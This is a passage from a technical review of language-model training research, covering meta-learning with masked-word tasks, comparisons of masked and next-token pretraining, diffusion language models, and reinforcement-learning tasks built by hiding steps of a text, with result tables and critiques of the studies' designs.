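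inner: θ′ = θ − α · ∇L(labelled examples; θ)

outer: θ ← θ − β · ∇L(other sentences; θ′)

Here θ stands for the model's weights, L for the loss, ∇L for its gradient, and α and β for the learning rates. The outer loop adjusts α as well as θ, so training also sets how far the weights move when the model adapts to new examples.

For example, suppose a model has a single weight θ, and its loss on a task is (θ − a)², where a is the right value for that task. Half the training tasks have a = 1 and half have a = 3. The best starting point is θ = 2, where the loss is 1 on either kind. With α = 0.25, one inner step on a task with a = 1 moves θ to 1.5 and cuts the loss to 0.25. The outer loop raises α further, up to 0.5 if the examples contain no noise, since at that value one step solves either task.

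Now suppose every training task has a = 1. The outer loop moves θ to 1, where the model needs no adaptation. A few noisy examples can only push θ away from 1, so the outer loop shrinks α towards zero. On a new task with a = 3, θ stays at 1 and the loss is 4, however many examples the model gets. Researchers call this meta-overfitting, or overfitting to the set of training tasks.

In the experiments, the inner loop took seven steps and each part of the network had its own learning rate. A small extra network used the labelled examples to set up the final classifier, so one model could handle tasks with different numbers of groups. The nested loops make training require more computation.

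### Results on new tasks

Bansal and colleagues made about two million tasks from Wikipedia, each built from two, three or four masked words. They started from BERT, a 2018 model with 110 million weights that had already been trained to predict masked words, partly on Wikipedia. After training, they fine-tuned each model on 12 new classification tasks, such as rating products from reviews or sorting political messages, and repeated this with ten different sets of examples. The table gives average accuracy by number of examples per class.

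| Training after BERT's pretraining | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.1 | 37.0 | 48.6 | 55.3 |
| Eight labelled datasets, ordinary training | 40.1 | 44.3 | 49.1 | 55.4 |
| Masked-word tasks, nested loops | 41.0 | 46.4 | 51.6 | 56.2 |
| Eight labelled datasets, nested loops | 46.0 | 50.9 | 55.5 | 57.0 |
| Both kinds of task, nested loops | 48.7 | 53.7 | 58.4 | 60.8 |

Training on masked-word tasks alone helped most with eight examples per class, and its advantage over plain BERT almost disappeared at 32. Part of the gain probably came from steadier fine-tuning. On airline tweets with eight examples per class, BERT's accuracy averaged 38% across the ten sets with a standard deviation of 17 points, while the masked-word model's averaged 51% with a standard deviation of 7. BERT also received no extra training, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of these particular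 tasks from that of longer training.

With nested loops, training on eight labelled datasets helped more on average than training on two million masked-word tasks. The advantage was largest where a test resembled one of the eight. On rating electronics from reviews with four examples per class, the model trained on labelled datasets, which included film reviews, scored 51.7 and the masked-word model 37.7. But the masked-word model did better at deciding whether a tweet mentions a disaster, a test that wasn't much like any of the labelled datasets. It scored 62.3, against 51.5 for the model trained on labelled datasets.

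### Overfitting to a few labelled datasets

The model trained only on labelled datasets was learning to ignore the examples. Its inner learning rates fell towards zero in most layers during training, the same symptom as in the one-weight example. This resembles the memorising solution in the regression experiments, except that a regression model needs the examples to identify which stored task it faces. Here the input is usually enough to identify the task, since a film review can only belong to the film-review dataset.

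Bansal and colleagues then built half the training tasks from masked words, so that a model could not solve those tasks without the examples. The learning rates stayed well above zero in most layers, even over much longer training. Accuracy also rose on SciTail, which tests whether one sentence about science follows from another. It went from 69.5% to 76.8% with four examples per class, even though five of the eight labelled datasets already tested this kind of inference. Masked-word tasks can therefore help even when they have little in common with the target task, because they continue to train the model to use examples.

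Training on masked-word tasks alone worked badly for SciTail. With four examples per class, the masked-word model scored 50.7, about chance, while plain BERT scored 58.5. BERT stayed ahead at every number of examples. This is probably because masked-word tasks all use single sentences, while SciTail uses sentence pairs. With 16 or 32 examples per class, the masked-word model also did worse than BERT at judging whether Amazon reviews were favourable, in all four product categories tested. The averages in the table above exclude SciTail and the four Amazon tests because each closely resembles one of the labelled datasets. This makes masked-word tasks look somewhat better than they do in the full results.

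### Which words to hide

The same group returned to the method a year later. Bansal, Gunasekaran and colleagues (2021), in *Diverse Distributions of Self-Supervised Tasks for Meta-Learning in NLP*, kept the model and the nested loops and changed only how they chose tasks. They suspected that random words made the tasks too easy. Sentences about "glacier", "sonnet", "tariff" and "kidney" have so little in common that a model can sort them by topic alone. They tried several alternatives:

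- **Frequency:** draw common words more often, in proportion to the logarithm of their frequency.
- **Word clusters:** sort the vocabulary into 500 clusters of related words and take all the words in a task from one cluster, such as "kidney", "liver", "lung" and "spleen".
- **Curriculum:** regroup the words during training according to which ones the model itself represents similarly, and gradually draw more tasks from these groups.
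- **Web text:** build the word-cluster tasks from web pages instead of Wikipedia.
- **Sentence clusters:** hide nothing, sort whole sentences into 200,000 clusters by meaning, and ask which cluster a sentence belongs to.

They also mixed in a task in which the model judges whether two sentences come from the same document. The table gives average accuracy with eight examples per class.

| How the tasks were chosen | Sentiment | Ratings | Entity types | Sentence pairs | Other text |
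|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random words | 59.1 | 41.9 | 61.4 | 52.9 | 44.8 |
| Frequency | 60.2 | 42.6 | 64.0 | 59.5 | 44.4 |
| Word clusters | 62.2 | 45.2 | 64.5 | 56.4 | 45.0 |
| Curriculum | 63.6 | 46.3 | 62.4 | 55.0 | 45.5 |
| Word clusters, web text | 64.7 | 45.2 | 70.7 | 55.9 | 46.6 |
| Sentence clusters | 61.1 | 45.1 | 51.7 | 52.6 | 43.5 |

Across 20 test tasks, the best version improved average accuracy by up to 4.2 points over random words, but no version was best on every task. The curriculum helped most on sentiment and ratings among the Wikipedia versions, while drawing words by frequency worked better for sentence pairs. Moving from Wikipedia to web text added six points on entity types, with the amount of data and computing held fixed.

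With 16 examples per class, adding the pair task raised the word-cluster model's accuracy on SciTail from 59.9 to 67.9. Plain BERT scored 65.7, so the model did worse than BERT when trained on millions of single-sentence tasks alone, and slightly better with the pair task.

### Many tasks with little spread

Bansal and colleagues also tested their models on each type of generated task, always with four groups, so guessing would score 25%. The model trained on random words scored 96.5% when the four words came from different clusters and 78.4% when they came from the same cluster. The model trained on word clusters scored about 97% on both.

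Random drawing almost never produces a task with four related words. If a vocabulary of 30,000 words falls into 500 clusters of equal size, about 240 million four-word subsets lie within a single cluster. That is one subset in 140 million, so a training set of four million random tasks would probably contain none. The tasks use different words, but nearly all require the model to tell unrelated topics apart, so even an enormous number of distinct tasks provides little variety in what it must learn.

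Sentence clusters are a stronger example of the same point. With 200,000 clusters there are about 7 × 10¹⁹ possible four-way tasks, about 2,000 times as many as four-word subsets allow, but training on these tasks gave the lowest accuracy in three of the five groups of tests. A model trained on sentence clusters scored 98.9% on new tasks of that type but only 53.0% on masked words from the same cluster, whereas the random-word model scored 91.7% on sentence clusters.

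These experiments changed the difficulty and variety of the tasks together, because related words make a task harder as well as different, so they cannot show which change produced the gains. Text variety matters separately, since even the word-cluster model fell from 96.9% to 75.2% on same-cluster tasks when the sentences came from the web instead of Wikipedia.

### Generated tasks for in-context learning

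In-context learning leaves the weights unchanged, so a model can be trained for it without an inner loop. In *Improving In-Context Few-Shot Learning via Self-Supervised Training*, Chen, Du and colleagues (2022) joined several generated examples into one long text and trained a model to predict each answer from the examples before it. They made four kinds of task from plain text: writing the next sentence, filling in hidden words, completing or judging the last phrase of a sentence, and sorting passages into types such as original and shuffled. The sorting tasks again used random labels, which forced the model to rely on earlier examples.

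On five tests of language understanding, the average score of a model with 125 million weights rose from 48.4 to 51.0. Unlike the 2020 BERT experiments, this study controlled for extra training. The same model scored 48.3 after additional next-token training on the documents used to make the tasks. Training on human-labelled datasets of a different type from the test lowered the average to 42.2, which again shows that a few mismatched tasks can hurt performance.

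About three quarters of the improvement came from two reading-comprehension tests. Chen, Du and colleagues attribute part of the benefit to similarity between the generated tasks and the tests, and found that giving both the same layout was vital. More training data brought diminishing returns. Adding more kinds of generated task did not necessarily help, which they attribute to the added tasks not being different enough to make the training more diverse.

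### Masked-word tasks during pretraining

All the models discussed so far had finished pretraining before they were trained on generated tasks. Africa, Weiss and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of Meta-Learning in Small Model Pretraining*, mixed generated tasks into pretraining. They trained four models with 11 to 570 million weights on English text. Each training step was, with equal probability, either ordinary next-token prediction or a masked-word task with 32 words and four labelled sentences for each. In the masked-word tasks, an inner loop of ten steps changed only a small classifier on top of the network, and an outer loop then updated the network itself.

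They compared these models with models of the same design trained only on next-token prediction, after 6,000 updates each. The table includes perplexity on held-out text. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model is choosing between, so lower is better.

| Weights | Training loss, next-token only | Training loss, mixed | Perplexity, next-token only | Perplexity, mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
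| 11 million | 5.31 | 4.44 | 786.9 | 422.4 |
| 65 million | 4.14 | 3.67 | 80.3 | 113.8 |
| 181 million | 3.89 | 3.49 | 77.9 | 78.6 |
| 570 million | 3.69 | 3.49 | 49.9 | 66.6 |

Africa and colleagues report that the mixed models reached the same loss 1.3 to 1.6 times sooner, but their perplexity was better only at the smallest size, and the loss figures may not be comparable. The paper's pseudocode logs a single loss value whichever kind of step the model takes. Guessing at random among 32 words gives a loss of log 32, or 3.47, lower than the loss of every next-token model in the table. If the logged figure includes masked-word steps, it would fall even if the model were no better at predicting text. Perplexity does not have this problem, and it gives little support to the claim of faster learning.

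The comparison matches the number of updates, although the paper describes it as matching compute. Each masked-word step includes ten extra inner updates, and the paper gives training times only for the mixed models (10 to 25 hours). Because updates were matched, the mixed models also had about half as many steps of next-token prediction, which may explain their worse perplexity. A fair test would match total computing time and report how much text each model was trained to predict.

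The models then learned to mark the names of people, places and organisations in several languages. After full fine-tuning, the mixed models gained about two to three points at the two larger sizes, though scores stayed at or below 35 out of 100. Each model had only one training run, so much of this gain could be due to chance. The paper's results for Tagalog and Cebuano, which were absent from fine-tuning, are inconsistent. For the largest model after full fine-tuning, one summary shows a relative gain of 8.1% and another a loss of 8.0%, perhaps because they average over different sets of runs.

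In a companion paper, Africa, Salhan and colleagues (2025) trained only the classifier of the 181-million-weight mixed model on Slovak, then tested the model on two Philippine languages, Tagalog and Cebuano. Its score for people's names rose to between 60 and 70 out of 100, while its scores for places and organisations stayed at zero. In the Slovak data, 88% of people's names were a single token, against 57% of organisations' names, so training tasks that hide one word at a time may help only with shorter names. The Slovak data also contained about eight times as many people as places, and this imbalance is another possible cause.

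### The objection from image recognition

*The Effect of Diversity in Meta-Learning* (Kumar, Deleu and Bengio, 2022) argues that more diverse training tasks do not improve meta-learning. The researchers tested MAML and five other methods on images, with eight ways of choosing training tasks. In a typical task, the model saw one labelled picture from each of five categories and had to sort new pictures into those categories. The table gives MAML's accuracy on miniImageNet, a collection of photographs with 64 training categories.

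| Training tasks | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| New random tasks throughout | 48.9 |
| One fixed batch of tasks, repeated | 48.8 |
| Tasks chosen for variety (two methods) | 48.1 and 49.0 |
| Half the tasks chosen for difficulty | 48.3 |
| One task, repeated | 36.7 |

Kumar and colleagues suggest that a model with limited capacity fits similar tasks well but learns a poor compromise when tasks differ widely. They also question whether developers need to collect more data when training on a handful of tasks works as well.

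The fixed batch still covered a wide range of categories, however. It held 32 tasks of five categories each, and that many random draws from 64 categories include about 59 of them on average. The program also used new photographs and shuffled the labels each time, which prevented the model from memorising them. The experiment therefore sharply reduced the number of tasks but barely narrowed the range of categories. When the model trained on only one task, which also narrowed that range, accuracy dropped by 12 points.

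The same design hurt performance more on Omniglot, a collection of handwritten characters, where 32 tasks can cover at most 160 of the 1,623 characters. All six methods did worse with the fixed batch than with new random tasks. Five lost between about one and four points, and the sixth, which had trained erratically in the study, lost 19.

The masked-word results probably also explain their finding that extra variety did not help. The two methods that choose tasks for variety fill each task with categories that look unlike one another. The equivalent in language is to take words from different clusters, and in the 2021 experiments this made tasks no harder than drawing words at random. Putting related words in the same task did help in those experiments. The comparison is imperfect, since choosing difficult tasks did not help on images either.

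Later results on images and other data are more mixed. *Towards Task Sampler Learning for Meta-Learning* (2023) found that when the test images came from a different dataset than the training images, choosing training tasks at random or for high variety usually beat choosing them for low variety. *Is Pre-training Truly Better Than Meta-Learning?* (2023) compared MAML with ordinary pretraining and found that MAML did better on high-diversity datasets and worse on low-diversity ones, though the differences were small.

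*Meta-learning to Address Data Shift in Time Series Classification* (2026) directly measured the similarity between training and test tasks. It grouped the training tasks by similarity and drew equally from each group, which reduced repeated practice on near-identical tasks. Performance rose on one test set, where this change brought the training tasks closer to the test tasks, and fell on another, where it did not.

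## Comparisons of masked and next-token pretraining

The masked-word tasks above were mostly used to train models that were already pretrained, but developers can also hide words throughout pretraining, as BERT's did. Masked and next-token prediction both turn ordinary text into a very large number of small exercises. For example, a bilingual phrase list gives a model practice in translation whether it predicts the next word or restores a hidden one. Liu and colleagues proved error bounds of the same order for the two objectives, so experiments are needed to determine which one makes a model better at new tasks.

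### How the two objectives differ

Next-token prediction turns the six-word sentence "The tenant must repair the roof" into six prediction problems, one for each word given the words before it. Masked prediction can use any word as the target and show any selection of the other five, which gives 6 × 2⁵ = 192 possible problems. *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings* (Prabhudesai, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes random masking as training on many orderings of the same text, including left to right.

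The 192 questions overlap heavily, so they offer far less variety than 192 different sentences would, but some of them have no counterpart in next-token prediction. If a glossary puts each term before its meaning, a next-token model is trained to give the meaning of a term, while a masked model is also trained to find the term for a meaning. Next-token models, including GPT-3, often cannot complete a fact in the reverse of the order in which they learned it. *Scaling up Masked Diffusion Models on Text* (2024) reports that a much smaller masked model, with 1.1 billion weights, avoided this failure, and training in both directions may explain why.

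Next-token prediction gets more training signal from the same text because it computes a loss on every token. A typical masked setup computes a loss only on the 15% of tokens it hides, but the model still has to process the whole text, so both methods use about the same amount of compute.

Next-token models also generate text more easily. They write one token at a time and can store and reuse their calculations for earlier tokens, because those calculations never depend on later tokens. In a masked model, every token can attend to every other, so each new token changes the calculations for the whole text.

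### Six pairings of architecture and objective

The largest controlled comparison comes from Wang, Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *What Language Model Architecture and Pretraining Objective Work Best for Zero-Shot Generalization?* (a different group from the one behind Super-NaturalInstructions). They trained three architectures:

- In a causal decoder, the design of GPT-3, each token attends only to earlier tokens.
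- In a non-causal decoder, the tokens of the prompt attend to one another in both directions, and the model writes the answer from left to right.
- In an encoder-decoder, one network reads the prompt in both directions and another writes the answer.

Each architecture was trained once with masked prediction and once with next-token prediction. The masked models restored hidden runs of three tokens on average, and the loss was computed on 18% of the tokens they processed. With next-token prediction, the causal decoder had a loss on every token, while the other two architectures read the first part of each text in both directions and predicted only the rest, which averaged about half the text.

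Each model trained on 168 billion tokens of web text and then on another 13 billion from T0's collection of prompted tasks. The researchers tested zero-shot performance on about 30 datasets in two overlapping suites. EAI-Eval has one prompt per dataset, mostly taken from the GPT-3 experiments, and T0-Eval has several prompts for each of T0's 11 held-out datasets. Guessing scores about 33 on EAI-Eval and 42 on T0-Eval.

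| Architecture | Objective | EAI-Eval, before tuning | EAI-Eval, after tuning | T0-Eval, after tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causal decoder | Next-token | 44.2 | 50.4 | 51.4 |
| Causal decoder | Masked | – | 47.1 | 50.3 |
| Non-causal decoder | Next-token | 43.5 | 48.9 | 54.0 |
| Non-causal decoder | Masked | – | 51.0 | 55.2 |
| Encoder-decoder | Next-token | 39.9 | 44.2 | 45.8 |
| Encoder-decoder | Masked | – | 51.3 | 60.6 |

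Immediately after pretraining, the next-token causal decoder did best. The table has no scores for masked models at this stage because they did so badly halfway through pretraining, when they scored 34.6 to 37.8 and the next-token models scored 39.6 to 42.4. Before tuning, even the next-token models did no better than guessing on T0-Eval.

After tuning, the masked encoder-decoder came first on both suites. With half the pretraining, it scored 56.5 on T0-Eval, higher than any other combination of architecture and objective scored with full pretraining. But it had 11 billion parameters and the decoders had 4.8 billion, because Wang and colleagues matched the models by amount of computation. Its 9.2-point lead over the GPT-style model on T0-Eval therefore combines the effects of objective, architecture and size.

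Comparisons within one architecture better isolate the effect of the pretraining objective. Relative to next-token pretraining, masked pretraining raised the tuned encoder-decoder's scores by 7.1 points on EAI-Eval and 14.8 on T0-Eval, and the non-causal decoder's by 2.1 and 1.2, but lowered the causal decoder's by 3.3 and 1.1. In these experiments, masked pretraining helped only models that could process the prompt in both directions. This is consistent with the T0 researchers' suggestion that masked pretraining helped their smaller models gain from instruction tuning.

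The choice of tests also affects the ranking. On the datasets that appear only in EAI-Eval, the causal decoders did much better, largely because one test asks for the last word of a passage, which is next-token prediction. Three EAI-Eval datasets are also among T0's training tasks, so the scores after tuning do not only measure performance on new tasks.

### Converting a model from one objective to the other

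Developers might want a next-token model for writing text and a masked model for tuning on many tasks. Wang and colleagues tested whether they could convert one into the other by changing which tokens may attend to which and continuing pretraining with the target model's objective.

*What Language Model Architecture and Pretraining Objective Work Best for Zero-Shot Generalization?* tested converting models from one pretraining objective to the other. A non-causal decoder pretrained with masking, when converted into a causal next-token decoder, needed 105 billion more tokens to reach the loss that a new model reached after 168 billion, a speed-up of 1.6 times. The opposite conversion needed only 51 billion, a speed-up of 3.3 times. Training the next-token model first and then converting it therefore takes 219 billion tokens to produce both models, compared with 336 billion for training each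 from scratch.

After tuning, the model converted to masked prediction scored 54.9 on T0-Eval, against 52.1 for a model trained only on next-token prediction for all 219 billion tokens. On EAI-Eval the converted model scored 52.3 against 51.3, but the next-token model also reached 52.3 when it attended to prompts in both directions during tuning. The extra masked training therefore helped only on T0-Eval. Converting an encoder-decoder into a causal decoder worked worse than training a new model.

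### Few-shot learning in DeBERTa

*BERTs are Generative In-Context Learners* (Samuel, 2024) showed that DeBERTa, a masked model, can learn from a prompt, despite the poor scores of masked models before tuning. DeBERTa has 1.5 billion parameters and was released in 2020, shortly after GPT-3. To generate text, Samuel added three mask tokens and an end-of-text marker after the prompt, had the model fill in the first mask, and repeated the process for each new token. With only one mask before the end marker, the model was likely to end the sentence. To choose between given answers, Samuel masked each token of an answer in turn, along with the two that follow it, and added up the log probabilities the model gave to the answer's tokens.

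Samuel compared it with the 1.3-billion-weight version of GPT-3 on the tests from the GPT-3 paper. The table gives average scores. The translation scores are BLEU scores, which measure overlap with a reference translation. Except for language understanding, the averages are calculated from the individual scores, because some of the published averages do not match them.

| Type of task | GPT-3, zero-shot | DeBERTa, zero-shot | GPT-3, few-shot | DeBERTa, few-shot |
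|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language understanding | 55.9 | 65.4 | 60.0 | 69.6 |
| Text completion and pronouns | 65.9 | 70.2 | 66.8 | 75.4 |
| Multiple-choice science and common sense | 52.8 | 52.6 | 55.2 | 55.6 |
| Questions answered from memory | 9.6 | 3.1 | 20.5 | 10.7 |
| Translation | 3.2 | 1.3 | 24.9 | 15.0 |

DeBERTa did better at language understanding and text completion, and GPT-3 did better at translation and at answering questions from memory. They did equally well on multiple-choice questions. Both improved when given examples, so in-context learning does not require next-token pretraining. With one example, DeBERTa averaged 68.4 on language understanding, close to the 68.9 of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 model.

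Samuel thinks masked models store fewer facts because they can often find the answer to a training question in the surrounding text. DeBERTa's training text was also smaller than GPT-3's and almost entirely English, which probably accounts for some of the gap in translation. But DeBERTa's training took more than three times as much computation as GPT-3's. DeBERTa processed about a trillion tokens and computed a loss on roughly 150 billion of them, while GPT-3 trained on 300 billion. The prompts favoured GPT-3, since Brown and colleagues had written them for that model. Samuel changed only the translation prompt, because the original had produced no meaningful output from DeBERTa.

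### Masked models tuned on instructions

Instruction tuning made masked models better zero-shot classifiers. *It's All in The [MASK]* (Clavié, Cooper and Warner, 2025) tuned ModernBERT-Large, a masked model with 395 million weights, on 20 million examples from the FLAN collection with single-token answers, replacing each answer with a blank for the model to fill in. The tuned model scored 43.1 on MMLU, a set of exam questions. Next-token models of similar size scored 35.8 (SmolLM2-360M) and 33.7 (Qwen2-0.5B), and a larger one with about a billion weights scored 45.8.

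The result depended heavily on a bug in training. The researchers had meant to hide random words in a fifth of the examples, as in pretraining, but the bug gave every hidden word the same meaningless label. The model trained with the bug scored higher than one trained without it (41.8) or one trained only on answers (37.1), and the pattern held across several random seeds. The researchers suspect that the useless examples kept the model from overfitting the tuning data.

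Clavié and colleagues also tuned two other masked models in the same way. RoBERTa-Large, an older model trained on less varied text, scored 33.1. A newer design, also trained on less varied text, scored 36.7. They conclude that a large and varied pretraining mix contributes more to zero-shot ability than the architecture does, though the three models differ in several other ways. The method can give only one-token answers, and they did not test few-shot prompts.

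Masked pretraining also helps when a model will train further on a single task. In *Should We Still Pretrain Encoders with Masked Language Modeling?*, Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard and colleagues (2025) trained 38 models with 210 million to 1 billion weights, using the same architectures and text for both objectives. After fine-tuning on up to 32,000 examples of a task, masked models generally did better, especially at classifying texts and finding answers in a passage. Next-token models matched or beat them at labelling individual words, and did better on most tasks early in pretraining. Models that spent the first quarter of pretraining on next-token prediction and the rest on masked prediction reliably beat those trained only on masked prediction.

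In *A Causal Language Modeling Detour Improves Encoder Continued Pretraining*, Touchent and de la Clergerie (2026) found a similar benefit when they adapted masked models to biomedical text. Temporarily switching to next-token prediction raised scores by 1.2 to 2.8 points in French and 0.3 to 0.8 in English, with the same data and computation. The gain disappeared when they froze the network's lower layers during the switch. They attribute the gain to the denser training signal of next-token prediction, which changed those layers far more than masked prediction did.

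### Diffusion language models

Most masked models hide a fixed share of the tokens. Diffusion language models instead draw a new mask rate t between 0 and 1 for each text, so the model sometimes fills in a few gaps and sometimes restores a text from almost nothing. The loss is

L = −(1/t) · Σ log p(hidden token | visible tokens), averaged over texts and values of t

Dividing the loss by the mask rate t gives every rate equal weight. In a text of 1,000 tokens, about 100 are hidden at t = 0.1 and each counts ten times, while about 500 are hidden at t = 0.5 and each counts twice. To answer a prompt, the model starts from a row of blanks, predicts all of them, keeps the predictions it is most confident about and repeats until no blanks are left. The training covers the case of a visible prompt followed by a blank answer, which is what the model faces in zero-shot and few-shot use.

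*Large Language Diffusion Models* (Nie, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) trained a masked model, LLaDA, from scratch with 8 billion weights. It also trained next-token models on the same text for comparison. The two kinds of model had identical architectures at 1 billion weights and differed slightly in size above that. With the same amount of computation, they performed about equally across six tests. The next table compares LLaDA with two next-token models from Meta on MMLU, hard reasoning problems (BBH) and school science questions (ARC-Challenge).

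| Model | Training tokens | MMLU, 5 examples | BBH, 3 examples | ARC-Challenge, zero-shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA 8B, masked | 2.3 trillion | 65.9 | 49.8 | 47.9 |
| LLaMA2 7B, next-token | 2 trillion | 45.9 | 37.3 | 46.3 |
| LLaMA3 8B, next-token | 15 trillion | 65.4 | 57.6 | 53.1 |

After training on a similar number of tokens, LLaDA did much better than the older model on two of the three tests. It matched the newer model on MMLU after training on less than a sixth as many tokens. The companies used different training texts, so data quality could account for much of this.

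In *Improved Large Language Diffusion Models*, Nie, Min and colleagues (June 2026) reported on a successor, iLLaDA, trained on 12 trillion tokens. It averaged 63.9 over eight tests, against 63.3 for Qwen2.5 7B, a next-token model from 2024 trained on 18 trillion tokens. iLLaDA did better on reasoning and worse on code. After instruction tuning, Qwen2.5 led by 77.1 to 67.1. Nie, Min and colleagues attribute this gap largely to the reinforcement learning that Qwen2.5 received and iLLaDA did not.

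*LLaDA2.0* (2025) describes larger diffusion models, with up to 100 billion weights. The largest averaged 73.2 on a wide set of tests, between two next-token models that scored 73.6 and 72.2. However, it started from the weights of a next-token model, so its result provides little evidence about masked pretraining from scratch.

Few-shot examples give instruction-tuned diffusion models little help. *Unlocking Prompt Infilling Capability for Diffusion Language Models* (Fujinuma and Sakaguchi, 2026) tested two of these models on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Adding 16 examples to the prompt raised LLaDA's accuracy from 70.8% to 73.1% but lowered the accuracy of Dream, which started from a next-token model, from 81.0% to 79.3%. Both models already knew how to answer such questions, so the examples added little.

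### Training one network on both objectives

A network can also learn from both objectives at once. In *Dual-objective Language Models*, Samuel and Charpentier (2025) trained 50 models of 470 million weights each, for 32 billion tokens per model. They varied the share of next-token prediction and how often the text repeated, from once to 128 times. The scores below average nine zero-shot tests, scaled so that guessing gives 0 and a perfect result gives 100. All the models in the table predicted from left to right.

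| Passes through the text | Next-token only | Best mixture | Share of next-token in the mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26.1 | 26.9 | 63/64 |
| 32 | 22.0 | 23.9 | 3/4 |
| 128 | 9.4 | 19.1 | 1/8 |

With fresh text, adding a small amount of masked prediction made almost no difference to left-to-right performance. Models trained mainly on next-token prediction with a little masking even beat purely masked models at filling in blanks. With heavily repeated text, next-token models started to overfit, and models trained on the mixture scored twice as high.

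Prabhudesai and colleagues traced masked models' resistance to overfitting to the variety of prediction tasks these models are trained on. They trained next-token models on repeated text in both the usual word order and several random ones. Adding orders steadily lowered the loss on new text, and with 16 orders it came close to that of a masked model. Hiding some of the input tokens while still predicting left to right did not help. In this experiment, more kinds of prediction made up for a lack of fresh text. The study measured loss on held-out text, so it does not show whether the models became better at new tasks.

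The masked models' advantage also took a lot of computation. On 100 million tokens, the best masked model needed 500 passes to reach a loss of 3.55, while the best next-token model reached 3.71 after 50. When trained on 500 million tokens, masked models did better than next-token models on seven of nine downstream tests, including science questions (79.1% against 67.8%), and slightly worse on the other two.

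### What the comparisons leave mixed together

Few of these studies change only the training objective. Masked prediction usually comes with bidirectional attention, and a diffusion model may need extra components. *Autoregressive vs. Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Vicentino, 2026) trained two small models on the same data and hardware for the same number of steps, but the masked model had 32% more weights. The two models' losses measured different things, so the losses could not be compared. The study also used one random seed and did not test the models on new tasks.

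The method of testing can affect scores as much as the choice of model. Qwen2.5 7B scores 70.4 on BBH in the first LLaDA paper and 63.9 in the second, both of which took its scores from other publications. This 6.5-point difference is ten times iLLaDA's average lead over Qwen2.5. The way a model writes its answers also affects its scores. *Large Language Continuous Diffusion Models* (2026) gives results for a model that can write either token by token or by filling in blanks. With 8 billion weights and the same pretraining, it averaged 63.6 the first way and 59.9 the second.

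Researchers have also put less effort into tuning masked models. Prabhudesai and colleagues used training settings that others had developed for next-token models, and Nie and colleagues trained the 8-billion-weight LLaDA once, without adjusting any settings. This favours next-token prediction, while DeBERTa's extra computation and the masked encoder-decoder's extra weights favour masking. The best-matched comparisons involve models of at most about 1 billion weights, and none of them varied the range of tasks in the pretraining text.

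### Why most large models still predict the next token

According to Vicentino, virtually all language models in production use next-token prediction. A major reason is the amount of computation needed. Earlier studies found that masked diffusion models need up to 16 times as much computation to reach the same loss when each text appears only once in training. Nie and colleagues note that loss measures task performance only indirectly, and their own models did not show a gap of this size in test scores. Prabhudesai and colleagues suggest that masked models need more computation because fewer tokens produce a loss in each update and because they have to learn many orders of prediction, while a next-token model can specialise in one.

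Text generation is another reason to use next-token pretraining. Samuel's method for generating text with DeBERTa has to reprocess the whole text for every new token. Masked diffusion models can fill in several tokens at once, and *Scaling up Masked Diffusion Models on Text* reports one that generated text 1.4 times as fast as a next-token model of equal quality, but only after 16 times as much pretraining.

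A developer can get the benefits of masking without using it from the start of pretraining. In the conversion experiments of Wang and colleagues, producing both kinds of model took less compute when training began with next-token prediction. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues likewise found that adding masked training to a finished next-token model worked better than giving a masked model more masked training.

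Masking has its clearest advantage when a model is trained on the same text dozens of times, but developers have usually trained large models on fresh text in a single pass. Prabhudesai and colleagues cite a projection that public human-written text could run out by 2028, which would make repeated passes more common.

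## Reinforcement learning tasks made by hiding parts of a text

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) needs answers that a program can check. In practice this limits it mostly to mathematics problems with a short final answer, code that comes with tests, and puzzles from hand-built environments. Developers usually discard proofs, textbook explanations and medical discussions, because no simple program can mark them. Many programming problems are unusable too. rStar-Coder has about 1.66 million machine-written problems, but working tests for only 380,000 of them.

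Tasks that pass this filter also stop being useful for training once a model passes or fails every attempt at them. In *Golden Goose*, Lu, Acuna and colleagues (2026) examined a model with 1.5 billion weights after long training on 136,000 tasks with checkable answers. Only about 25% of the tasks still produced both successes and failures in 16 attempts.

### Hiding a step and offering alternatives

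Golden Goose makes multiple-choice questions, which a program can mark, from text that a program cannot mark. A language model (GPT-5 in these experiments) picks a few consecutive steps that matter to the reasoning in a passage, replaces them with a blank, and writes several wrong alternatives of similar style and length. The model being trained is given the passage with the blank and the options in random order, and receives a reward of 1 for choosing the original text.

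One example comes from a chemistry textbook, which explains why adding ammonia to copper sulphate solution gives a dark blue liquid and a precipitate. The hidden step is the reaction of ammonia with water to form ammonium and hydroxide ions. In one wrong option ammonia reacts with hydroxide, and in another ammonia loses an electron. To choose correctly, the model has to work out which reaction supplies the hydroxide used in the next line.

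The check compares the model's choice with the hidden text, so it is reliable only if the other options are actually wrong. In a programming example, the hidden line allocates memory for an array of five integers. One of the "wrong" options allocates about twice as much memory as the array needs on a typical modern computer. The program would still run with that option, but a model that chose it would receive no reward.

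The passages came from a mathematics forum with many proofs, the rStar-Coder problems that lack tests, and questions from nearly 12,000 university textbooks. These yielded over 0.7 million tasks, and the 1.5-billion-weight model solved about 70% of them on some attempts but not others. The comparison with 25% for the older tasks exaggerates the advantage of the new ones, because the model had already trained on the older tasks. A fresh batch of ordinary problems would probably have had a share above 25% too.

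Lu and colleagues also had the model write the missing steps itself, with a second model as judge. On the mathematics tasks, the model failed every attempt at over 83% of these open-ended questions. It tended to ignore the blank and solve the whole problem from the beginning, so its answer did not match the missing steps. Multiple choice avoided this, but with only three options most questions were too easy, because the model could find faults in the wrong options. With nine options, over 70% of the questions were of useful difficulty.

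The number of options is only one influence on how often a model earns a reward it does not deserve. Guo, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Multiple-Choice Questions for RLVR*, write the chance of a correct choice after faulty reasoning as

(1 − λ) · s + λ/n

Here n is the number of options, λ is the weight of pure guessing, and s is how strongly the model still favours the right option because the others look wrong. If λ = 0.5 and s = 0.4, the chance is 0.37 with three options and 0.26 with nine. More convincing wrong options that cut s to 0.1 would lower the chance to 0.22 with only three options. In the experiments, two-option training worked much better when the wrong option was tempting. A 7-billion-weight model scored 47.0 on a ten-option test after training with the most tempting wrong options, and 39.9 after training with the least tempting.

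### Gains from further training

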